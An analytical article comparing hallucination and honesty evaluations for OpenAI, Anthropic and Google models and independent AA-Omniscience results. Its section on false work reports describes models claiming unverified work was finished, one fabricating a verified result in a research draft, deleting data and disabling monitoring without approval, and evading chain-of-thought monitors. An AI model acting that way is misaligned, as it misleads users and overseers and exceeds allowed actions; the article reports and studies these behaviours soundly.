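When OpenAI released GPT-5, users and researchers could compare a fast model with a reasoning model of the same generation. That became harder on 6 August 2026, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with Sol and Luna. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol with a slider for how much effort it puts into a response, and Free and Go users got a new default model for everyday chats. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, kept the July versions of Sol and Luna.

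After this change, a quick answer in ChatGPT could come from a reasoning model set to low effort, and there was no separate fast model to compare it with. Users can still compare Sol at low and high effort, but that measures only the effect of thinking at answer time. The older comparison of gpt-5-main with gpt-5-thinking at least included a then-current non-reasoning model.

The August test is therefore one of the last in which OpenAI compared its reasoning models with an Instant model, and the reasoning models did better. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort available in ChatGPT, to reflect the vast majority of use, and probably did the same for the hallucination tests. Sol's advantage might come partly from its size, since larger models tend to be more factual. Size can't explain Luna's advantage, because OpenAI describes Luna as smaller than GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna,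 presumably doing little thinking, made about 30% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on two test sets and over 60% fewer on the set of high-stakes questions.

This is good evidence against the idea that reasoning training necessarily makes a model less truthful than a fast model of similar size. But Luna is also newer, and OpenAI may have used better data or done more work on factuality that had nothing to do with reasoning. Shorter answers may also have contributed. On HealthBench, Luna's answers were 18% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's and Sol's were 21% shorter, although both models wrote slightly longer answers on the clinician version of the test. Shortening answers by about a fifth can't explain a 60% fall in errors, but it could explain a good part of a 30% fall in answers containing an error.

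### Astra and Terra at low effort

OpenAI again used flagged conversations to test GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. It reported that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat errors that users had reported. The improvements were "particularly pronounced at very low latency and reasoning settings", according to OpenAI.

A larger gap at low effort could mean that Sol relied more on thinking to avoid mistakes, or that Astra benefits less from extra thinking or even does worse with it. The gap alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, since it depends on how both models change with effort.

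In either case, Astra's advantage at very low effort probably comes from what the model learned in training, such as more facts or a better ability to recognize gaps in its knowledge, rather than from thinking for longer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Because all three changed, the comparison with Sol can't show which one reduced the errors.

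The launch announcement also gave a single hallucination rate for Astra, which OpenAI changed from 4.2% to 2% after publication and then back to 4.2%. The first change was larger, in relative terms, than the improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. A note in the announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." A company that tests several effort levels and publishes the best result will report a better score than most users get. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

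The largest reduction is for GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released on 26 October 2026. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, describes it as the middle model in OpenAI's range and the successor to GPT-5.6 Terra, at about half the price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality and coding". Blake's article gives rates of 53.6% and 16.7% at low reasoning effort, a 69% reduction if the first is GPT-5.6 Terra's.

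Blake's reading of the second rate, that the model still fails in about one response in six, is probably far too pessimistic for everyday use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests Terra on flagged conversations, as the Astra card did. If the rates come from that test, they measure errors on prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had got them wrong. OpenAI warned in the Astra card that error rates on such prompts should be much higher than in normal use.

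If the 53.6% rate is GPT-5.6 Terra's, a reasoning model from July 2026 still made errors in more than half of its answers to hard prompts when it did little thinking. The later drop to 16.7% at the same low setting suggests that the error rate could fall a lot without making the model think more.

### Why the reductions can't be multiplied

OpenAI measured Sol's 60% reduction in false claims against GPT-5.5 Instant, not GPT-5.2, and presumably measured Terra's 69% reduction against an older Terra, not Sol. The two reductions therefore can't be applied in sequence to GPT-5.2's 0.8% rate of false claims to estimate the rates for Sol and Terra.

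A reduction measured on hard prompts may not carry over to ordinary ones, even with a continuous chain of baselines. For example, a new model could cut the error rate on hard prompts from 50% to 20% but leave it at 1% on easy prompts. On a test of only hard prompts, errors would fall by 60%. If only 2% of real prompts were hard, the overall rate would fall from 1.98% to 1.38%, a reduction of 30%. OpenAI acknowledges that it chose its August prompts to show where models are most likely to hallucinate, and that the results don't reflect how often they do so in ordinary use.

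OpenAI also changed what it counted as an error. Until GPT-5.2, the rate per answer included only answers with a major error. In the 2026 cards, it includes answers with any factual error, which makes the rate higher for the same answers.

The grading may also have changed between August and December 2025, when gpt-5-thinking's error rate per claim fell but its error rate per answer rose. If its answers were as long in December as in August, the December rates would mean only 0.08 false claims per answer, and nearly nine in ten of those would have to be major errors, each in a different answer. Either the answers had become much longer or the grader had started to treat errors differently.

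Finally, the baselines change. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and again in June. Testing mistakes add further noise. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original test.

The comparisons within each card avoid most of these problems, since OpenAI usually ran both models on the same prompts with the same grader. They support the conclusion that Sol, Luna and Astra each made fewer factual errors than their baselines on hard prompts, but not any specific figure for the total reduction since GPT-5.

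### False reports of work after GPT-5

OpenAI also kept testing for fabricated actions, with mixed results for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test ordinary ChatGPT use, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol and GPT-5.5 each write a new final response, and used an automated judge to label the responses. Sol misrepresented whether it had completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often.

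These reductions are uncertain. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold that would flag about one in ten categories with no real change, and it didn't correct for testing many categories. When it compared simulated GPT-5.5 responses with real ones, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5, slightly more than the 30% reduction, which is a factor of about 1.4. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error, but perhaps not all.

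However, OpenAI's wording suggests that simulated Sol fabricated facts more often than simulated GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not list this among the significant changes, but it writes that it doesn't consider "the increases" particularly high-risk, because the overall rate of fabricated facts is very low and the judge for that category is known to be imprecise.

The judge's reliance on the models' chains of thought is a harder problem, because other tests in the same card show how it might miss more of Sol's false reports. When GPT-5.5 faced broken tools or impossible coding tasks, it often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. In its reasoning, Sol more often noted that the tools were unavailable, treated the failure as temporary or planned to be open about it, but its final response sometimes still presented unverified work as finished. A monitor that sees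 only the reasoning would catch GPT-5.5's false reports but miss Sol's. Some of the 30% reduction could therefore reflect false reports that the judge missed.

OpenAI reports in the card that, in coding work inside the company, Sol took actions at severity level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI also saw "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", but it gives no separate rate for either model. It notes that overclaiming success is usually of low severity, so a rise in level 3 actions is little evidence of how often Sol overclaimed. The card therefore doesn't show that Sol invents results more often than GPT-5.5, a claim that some have drawn from these results.

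Still, the individual cases are serious. In one, Sol updated an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, though it knew this was false. When challenged, Sol found that the script had been given the expected answer instead of computing it. This is a fabricated action, like o3's false reports of completed tasks, but it appeared in a document that other researchers might rely on.

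OpenAI suspects that severe actions rose partly because of Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which OpenAI's staff commonly use. Instructions that stressed persistence could make the problem worse. If OpenAI is right, this would connect more reasoning with worse behaviour, but the card doesn't compare severe actions at different effort levels. The simulation was reasonably realistic. When a model had to pick the real coding session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

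The evidence that Astra gives fewer false reports is stronger, because two of the tests covered the final response as well as the reasoning. The first used coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into dishonesty, and counted false reports of completed actions, tool access, checks or background work. At maximum effort, Sol's rate was about four times Astra's. The second gave the model a task that would normally require a web search, but no working search tool, and measured how often it failed to mention that it couldn't search. Sol's rate on this test was about ten times Astra's. Because Sol's rates can't exceed 100%, Astra's were at most about 25% on the first test and 10% on the second.

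Users should see lower rates than these because OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour. The ratios may also be larger than at ordinary settings if Sol behaves worst at maximum effort, as OpenAI's explanation of Sol's persistence would imply. OpenAI built several of Astra's other tests only after it had finished training the model, so it couldn't have trained the model on them directly, but it doesn't say whether it also built the two deception tests after training.

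In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for actions at severity level 3 or above. This is weaker evidence of honesty because the flags cover much more than false reports and OpenAI again relied on the chain of thought to assign them. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

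## What did Anthropic and Google report for newer Claude and Gemini models?

Anthropic and Google both reported that their reasoning models did better on factual questions after mid-2025, but they measure this differently. Anthropic separates right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and for some models it compares results with thinking on and off. Google mostly reports accuracy, which rises when a model gets more questions right, even if it still answers all the others incorrectly instead of abstaining. In Anthropic's results, newer Claude models often got more questions right, but at least two of them also got more wrong.

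### Right, wrong and unsure answers from Claude

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results from three closed-book tests: 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of niche questions written by people; AA-Omniscience; and SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. An older or smaller Claude model graded each answer as correct, incorrect or, if the tested model declined to answer, unsure.

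Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 without thinking and with a thinking budget of about 16,000 tokens. With thinking, it got more questions right than any earlier Claude model on all three tests. On SimpleQA Verified, it led by 11 percentage points. Nearly all of that lead depended on thinking, since Opus 4.5 without thinking only matched its predecessor, Opus 4.1, with thinking. Thinking also raised the number of correct answers on AA-Omniscience.

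Opus 4.5 gave about as many wrong answers as earlier models on 100Q-Hard and AA-Omniscience, and tended to give more on SimpleQA Verified. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified improved by 11 points, so readers would not have seen the extra errors if Anthropic had published only accuracy. Anthropic concluded that it was "still far from removing factual hallucinations in the absence of external tools."

It is less clear whether thinking caused the extra errors. Thinking made Opus 4.5 abstain less on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, but not on 100Q-Hard. Because the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, thinking increases wrong answers only if abstentions fall by more than correct answers rise. On SimpleQA Verified, correct answers rose by about 11 points, so abstentions would have to fall by more than that. Anthropic concluded only that thinking's effect on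 abstention depended on the test.

### More effort, more guesses

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic made "net score" its main measure of factual honesty. Net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a measure AA-Omniscience also uses. Anthropic also published the percentage of right answers, so readers can calculate how often the model was wrong and how often it abstained. For example, a model with 45% right and a net score of 15 got 30% wrong and abstained on 25%.

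Opus 4.6 with thinking had the highest net scores of the Claude models tested, and Anthropic found that thinking helped consistently across model sizes. Because only the thinking changed in these comparisons, they are fairly strong evidence that more reasoning doesn't always make a model less truthful, at least on short questions.

However, Anthropic also tested a higher reasoning effort, which encouraged the model to spend more computation on each question. Opus 4.6 then got more questions right, but its net score fell, so its wrong answers must have increased by more than its right ones. It was answering questions on which it would otherwise have abstained. The change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA looked similar.

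The same thing happened in other languages. ECLeKTic, a Google test, draws its questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Anthropic asked each question in its original language, covering 12 languages in total, so this tested obscure knowledge rather than translation. Opus 4.6 got its best net score with thinking. Thinking with high effort produced the most right answers but a slightly lower net score.

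Anthropic's description of the effort setting suggests two explanations. Longer thinking may lead the model to accept a poor guess, or the encouragement to keep trying may make it less likely to give up, whatever it finds while thinking. Researchers could distinguish between these by varying the length of thinking without encouraging the model to answer.

Some users may prefer higher effort even if it lowers the net score. For example, if it produced ten more answers per hundred questions, four right and six wrong, the net score would fall by two points, but someone who minds a wrong answer half as much as they value a right one would still prefer higher effort.

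Anthropic also asked crowdworkers to chat with the models and try to elicit false statements. Raters compared each model's honesty with that of Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 with thinking had the highest win rate. These chats are closer to ordinary conversation than a quiz is, but the win rate measures only which model raters judged more honest, not how often either made false statements. The thinking budget was 64,000 tokens, four times the budget in the other tests, which Anthropic warns may confound the comparison.

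### Later Claude models sometimes abstained less

Wrong answers did not keep falling through 2026, as they should have if Anthropic had trained its models steadily towards abstaining when unsure. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower. The extra guesses were wrong at least as often as right, as they were when Opus 4.6 ran at high effort.

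Claude Fable 5, which shares an Anthropic system card with Mythos 5, also ranked differently depending on the measure. It came first on the AA-Omniscience Index and on factual recall, but only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a different weakness: "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was in fact unsure of. Teaching the model more facts would leave it unsure less often, but wouldn't fix the behaviour. If Anthropic is right about the model's uncertainty, the model had the information it needed to hedge or abstain and didn't use it. That should make the problem easier to train away than if the model couldn't tell what it knows, though its appearance in a mid-2026 model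 suggests that it isn't trivial to fix.

### False premises, pressure and missing tools

Anthropic's cards include several other honesty tests, whose results are easy to mistake for hallucination rates. One uses questions about things that do not exist, such as "the Martinez-Singh hypothesis of atoll succession". Anthropic first asks the model directly whether the thing exists, then asks a question that assumes it does. The model counts as dishonest if it says the thing does not exist when asked directly but goes along with the false premise in the second question.

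Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of dishonesty of the models in its card, with thinking on or off. In the next card, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored above 96% for honesty, and Anthropic considered the test effectively saturated. But the test measures whether a model goes along with a user against its own better judgement. A model that treats the invented hypothesis as real both times also counts as honest, because its answers are consistent. A model could therefore score above 96% and still make things up about nonexistent concepts more than 4% of the time.

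Anthropic's description of how Opus 4.5 rejected these questions is more reassuring, because the responses were sensible ones to give about an unfamiliar name. The model typically responded that the premise might be fabricated, or that it might be true but too obscure or too recent for the model to have learned.

MASK, another test in the cards, measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or system prompt pushes it to. The figure in the headline of *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) seems to come from this test. If so, it doesn't mean that Opus 4.7 hallucinates 8% of the time. The article notes that Anthropic gives no single hallucination rate, because it measures several kinds of hallucination.

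Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. The result for the user is the same as a hallucination, but the cause is obedience rather than a gap in knowledge, and one problem could easily get worse while the other improves.

Anthropic's "input hallucination" category is the closest to a fabricated action. It covers models that ignore instructions in the prompt, make up the contents of files or respond as if they had a tool they lack. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on it, alongside sections on factual hallucinations, false premises and MASK. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, Anthropic's broader automated audit also tracks input hallucination, along with important omissions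 and failures to disclose bad behaviour. OpenAI's tests with broken browsing tools measure some of the same behaviour, but Anthropic's category is wider, so the two companies' rates aren't comparable.

### What Google's tests measure

Google's published results rely on two of its own benchmarks. One of them, SimpleQA Verified, is a closed-book test of 1,000 short questions. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research made it from OpenAI's SimpleQA to correct wrong labels, remove redundant questions and reduce bias towards certain topics. With 1,000 questions, chance should move a score by only about 1.5 points in either direction.

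The FACTS suite has four parts. FACTS Parametric tests facts from memory, FACTS Search lets the model use a search tool, FACTS Grounding requires an answer based on a supplied document, and FACTS Multimodal asks about images. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google collected questions of interest to many users for the memory test and kept those that were hard for models. Every answer must appear in Wikipedia, so the model has probably seen it in training. The questions also avoid facts that change, so a question about the US president has to specify a year.

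If the models Google used to filter out easy questions resembled Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filtering can favour newer models, as OpenAI's use of flagged conversations can. Because answers had to appear in Wikipedia, a wrong answer is more likely to reflect poor recall than a fact the model never saw. The test is therefore a weaker measure of what a model does with questions it has no chance of answering correctly.

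The table shows the scores that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, taken from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces them. The third column is 100% minus the second, so it includes both wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified, right | SimpleQA Verified, wrong or abstained | FACTS suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% | 27.9% | 70.5% |
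| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 45.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.9% | 65.1% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | 70.7% | 50.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro improved by nearly 18 points on SimpleQA Verified, far too much to be chance. Its score means it got at most 27.9% of the questions wrong, which is good for users whatever the reason for the improvement.

But it shows almost nothing about how readily the models abstain. If neither Gemini model ever abstained, the newer one would give 39% fewer wrong answers purely because it is more accurate, while its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience definition would stay at 100%. It's also possible that Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on a fifth of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on none, in which case the newer model would have given slightly more wrong answers. This is plausible because Claude's accuracy and errors both rose on this same test with Opus 4.5.

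The comparison with other companies' models has the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest accuracy, but if it abstained on 43% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro never abstained, Claude gave no more wrong answers than Gemini. GPT-5.1's score is also surprisingly low, given that gpt-5-thinking got 55% on the original SimpleQA. GPT-5.1 may have abstained more, though the questions and perhaps the settings were also different.

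### Where Gemini 3 Pro improved

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the error rate fell by 55% on FACTS Search and by 35% on FACTS Parametric from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Multimodal scores were generally the lowest. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score at 68.8%, but its model card had reported 70.5% a month earlier, so scores from the two publications probably shouldn't be mixed.

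The fall on FACTS Parametric is close to the 39% fall in answers that weren't right on SimpleQA Verified, the other memory test. The larger improvement on FACTS Search may owe a lot to better use of the search tool. That improvement matters more than memory to users who always have search on, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves without search.

The suite as a whole improved much less. By the model card's scores, the share of failed answers fell from 36.6% to 29.5%, a reduction of 19%. If failures fell by 55% in one part and 35% in another, the remaining parts together must have improved by less than 19%, and may well have got worse. Those parts include grounding, which requires the model to stick to a document, so better memory helps little. This estimate is rough because it combines November scores with December reductions and assumes that Google's "error rate" counts every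 failed answer. Still, it suggests that Gemini 3 Pro improved mainly at recalling and finding facts, and little or not at all at avoiding unsupported statements.

### What Google published in 2026

Factuality is less prominent in Google's later documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists reasoning, multimodal capabilities, tool use, multilingual performance and long inputs among the areas it evaluates, but not factuality.

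Google was criticized in the spring for not disclosing hallucination rates for its newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash. Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* contrasted the company with Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish such measurements in their system cards. Mashable reported that Google's most recent accuracy data were still the FACTS results from December. A Google spokesperson replied that the company planned to publish more about the newest models' safety evaluations with the rest of the Gemini 3.5 series, which it expected to release in June.

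Google published a long safety document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), with Gemini 4 Argon, which it made generally available on 13 October 2026. The report's main risk chapters cover misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. The report also assesses whether Argon games its instructions, cheats or oversteps its task. Some fabricated actions could count as cheating, such as reporting a test that the model never ran, but a wrong date in a biography wouldn't.

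Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, at first only for selected cybersecurity specialists. In the announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described it as Google's strongest model, emphasizing cybersecurity and long tasks. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which has entries up to 5 November, includes a card for Argon but none for Carbon.

Outside testers provide the clearest results for Carbon, and those results are again mixed. Carbon ranks first on AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), but it has a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026).

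### No matched comparison from either company

Anthropic's publications are much more useful than Google's for judging whether a model guesses, because they include wrong answers and unflattering results, such as the extra errors of Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.1. However, Google's scores come from a public test and can be compared across companies, unlike scores on Anthropic's internal 100Q-Hard.

Only Anthropic's comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off provide direct evidence on the link between reasoning and hallucination. They show the effect of thinking at answer time, not of reasoning training. Google's table for Gemini 3 Pro has one result per model and none with thinking off, so it can't isolate either effect.

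Neither company compares a model that went through reasoning training with an otherwise identical one that didn't, so a reported drop in hallucination from one Claude or Gemini model to the next doesn't show whether reasoning training reduces or increases hallucination. The drop could have other causes. Anthropic says it trains Claude to recognise the limits of its knowledge, and Gemini 3 Pro could have learned more facts in pretraining.

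## What do independent tests of recall from memory show?

The most useful independent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, because Artificial Analysis has run dozens of models on it both with and without reasoning. Reasoning nearly always produced more right answers, and in about two thirds of cases it also produced fewer wrong ones. It had no consistent effect on how readily a model guessed when it couldn't recall the answer. Guessing varied much more between developers, and between versions from the same developer.

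### How AA-Omniscience works

The 6,000 questions in the original version cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues built an automated agent on GPT-5 to write the questions. The agent took facts from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and turned each into a question with one short answer. It then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or made sense only with the source at hand. For example, it dropped a question about the last-modified date of the Python 3.13 documentation.

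Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. The results therefore measure performance on expert-level questions and are weak evidence about error rates in everyday use. The researchers acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 could bias the test if the wording of the questions suits models from the same family.

The model is told to give just the answer and encouraged to abstain if it doesn't know. A grading model compares the response with the reference answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model responds that it would need to check a source to be certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

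A few grading rules affect the hallucination rate. If a model says it doesn't know but then names two candidates, the response counts as not attempted. An empty response also counts as not attempted, so a technical failure can look like caution. But the grader marks "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is the version number "1.5.0", so some recorded hallucinations are only imprecise answers.

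Accuracy, the hallucination rate and the index (right minus wrong) have the same formulas as for SimpleQA, except that the denominators also include partially correct answers, *p*. The hallucination rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), and the index is 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). With this many questions, chance should move a hallucination rate by only about one percentage point.

### Results at launch

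Jackson and colleagues published the first results on 16 November 2025. Only three of the 36 models had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The other 33 were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it guessed less. It got 36% of the questions right, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort each got 39%, but its hallucination rate was 48%, compared with 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%, but got only 16% right. Results varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

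Among models with published weights, whose sizes are known, larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. For example, in the fuller results that Jackson and colleagues had published by March 2026, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning on rose from 6% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 15% at 14 billion and 18% at 235 billion. Their hallucination rates at those sizes were 92%, 75% and 77%.

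This partly supports OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini's poor results in April 2025, that smaller models know less and so hallucinate more. A small model lacks the knowledge to answer more of the questions, but it can decline to answer them instead of guessing.

In the March 2026 data, o3 answered 38% of all questions correctly and 54% incorrectly, compared with 35% and 45% for o1. This raised the hallucination rate from 69% for o1 to 87% for o3. The independent test confirms the pattern OpenAI had found on PersonQA, where o3 attempted more questions than o1 and most of the extra answers were wrong.

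However, o3 was not unusual for its time. As with SimpleQA, whether it looks worse than non-reasoning models depends on which one it is compared with. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in the same week, had a hallucination rate of 80% and gave wrong answers to 60% of all questions. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, also a non-reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 38%.

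### The same models with and without reasoning

The March 2026 data contain 55 pairs in which the same model, or two closely related versions, appears with and without reasoning. The table shows all 12 pairs in which the reasoning version got at least 30% of the questions right. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then the result with reasoning at the highest effort listed. The error rate is calculated from the other two measures.

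| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29% → 38% | 90% → 51% | 64% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% → 40% | 66% → 46% | 41% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% → 46% | 75% → 60% | 45% → 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% → 46% | 76% → 61% | 42% → 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% → 33% | 93% → 82% | 71% → 54% |
| GPT-5 | 28% → 41% | 86% → 82% | 62% → 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28% → 32% | 51% → 47% | 37% → 32% |
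| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% → 54% | 90% → 92% | 49% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24% → 31% | 80% → 89% | 60% → 61% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 26% → 30% | 80% → 95% | 59% → 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% → 34% | 48% → 65% | 37% → 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% → 44% | 61% → 80% | 43% → 45% |

Reasoning lowered the hallucination rate in 7 of these 12 pairs and raised it in 5. In the full set, the rate was lower with reasoning in 32 pairs and higher in 23. If reasoning had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 23 would occur more than a quarter of the time. The rate fell by an average of 2.5 points, but some individual changes were much larger, including a 39-point fall for GPT-5.1 and a 29-point rise for GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Z AI.

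Reasoning has a clearer advantage on the other measures. Accuracy rose in 49 of the 55 pairs, and the average change across all 55 was a gain of 4.4 points. The error rate fell in 36 pairs. The index improved in 47, although a few of those improvements were tiny.

The measures can move in opposite directions, as they did for Gemini 3 Flash. With reasoning, its wrong answers fell from 49% to 42% of all questions, but its hallucination rate rose from 90% to 92%. That rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Reasoning left fewer of those, but the model guessed at nearly all of them. A user would probably still prefer the version with reasoning.

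For other models, the extra guessing added more wrong answers than right ones. GLM-4.6 with reasoning got 7 more questions right per hundred but 17 more wrong. The September 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 4 more right and 14 more wrong.

Whether reasoning raised or lowered the hallucination rate depended heavily on the developer. Reasoning lowered the rate in six of seven Claude pairs, all four DeepSeek pairs and both pairs from xAI, the developer of Grok. It raised the rate in all three pairs from Amazon, both Hermes 4 pairs and three of the four from Google. These differences are more likely to come from how developers train their models' thinking modes than from writing out a chain of thought, which should have a much more uniform effect if it caused guessing by itself. Some developers may teach the model to stop when it doesn't find an answer.

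Eleven of the pairs don't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning. Nine compare Qwen3 models that Alibaba trained separately for thinking and for direct answers. In the other two, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the version "without" reasoning ran at minimal effort, so it may have reasoned a little. Leaving out these 11 pairs gives 24 falls and 20 rises, which is even closer to an even split. The counts also depend on the effort setting. At a lower setting, GPT-5.2 and two of the Amazon models would move from the rises to the falls, though GPT-5.2 only barely.

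Artificial Analysis normally sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This could add a few wrong answers on the reasoning side. The March data also list Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus with hallucination rates of 0%, which the 55 pairs exclude. These are almost certainly missing values, since Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% at launch.

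Most importantly, the pairs can't show the effect of reasoning training, because a model with thinking switched off has still had that training. GPT-5.1 without reasoning had a hallucination rate of 90%, far above GPT-4o's 38%, so switching thinking off doesn't turn a newer model back into an older one. But the pairs are good evidence that thinking before an answer doesn't generally make models guess more.

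### How a model can lead on accuracy and still guess

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, and an index of 20, both at its highest effort setting (Jackson and colleagues). The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so GPT-5.5 must have answered 37% of the questions wrong and abstained or given a partial answer on the other 6%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore 37/43, or about 86%.

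Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55% of the questions right and 22% wrong, and left 22% unanswered or partly answered, which gives a hallucination rate of 50%. For every hundred questions, GPT-5.5 would give about two more right answers and 15 more wrong ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The same calculation lets us track hallucination rates for the main developers' models through the year, even where Artificial Analysis highlighted only accuracy and the index. The table's rates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 could be off by a few points because they are calculated from rounded scores. The results for the two Claude models are from August 2026, when Jackson and colleagues listed them in first and second place.

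| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38% | 54% | 87% | −15 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 49% | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 32% | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44% | 45% | 80% | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
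| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 60% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61% | 24% | 62% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 65% | 22% | 63% | 43 |

OpenAI's reasoning models had hardly improved on hallucination rate since April 2025. When GPT-5.5 couldn't recall an answer, it guessed about as often as o3 had a year earlier. But it recalled more of the answers, so its error rate was much lower, at 37% compared with 54% for o3.

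GPT-5.1 was the exception, with a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 on this test, although it did slightly worse on OpenAI's own test of ordinary ChatGPT prompts. The two results are compatible because AA-Omniscience explicitly invites the model to abstain, which ChatGPT users normally don't do, and because a long answer can contain more errors than a single name or number. GPT-5.1's greater tendency to abstain didn't carry over to GPT-5.2 at its highest effort.

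By September, GPT-6 Astra led Jackson and colleagues' index with a score of 44. Its accuracy wasn't among the three highest, so it was at most about 65%. At most 21% of its answers were therefore wrong, and its hallucination rate was at most about 60%, well below GPT-5.5's. This gives some independent support to OpenAI's claim that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors, at least compared with GPT-5.5.

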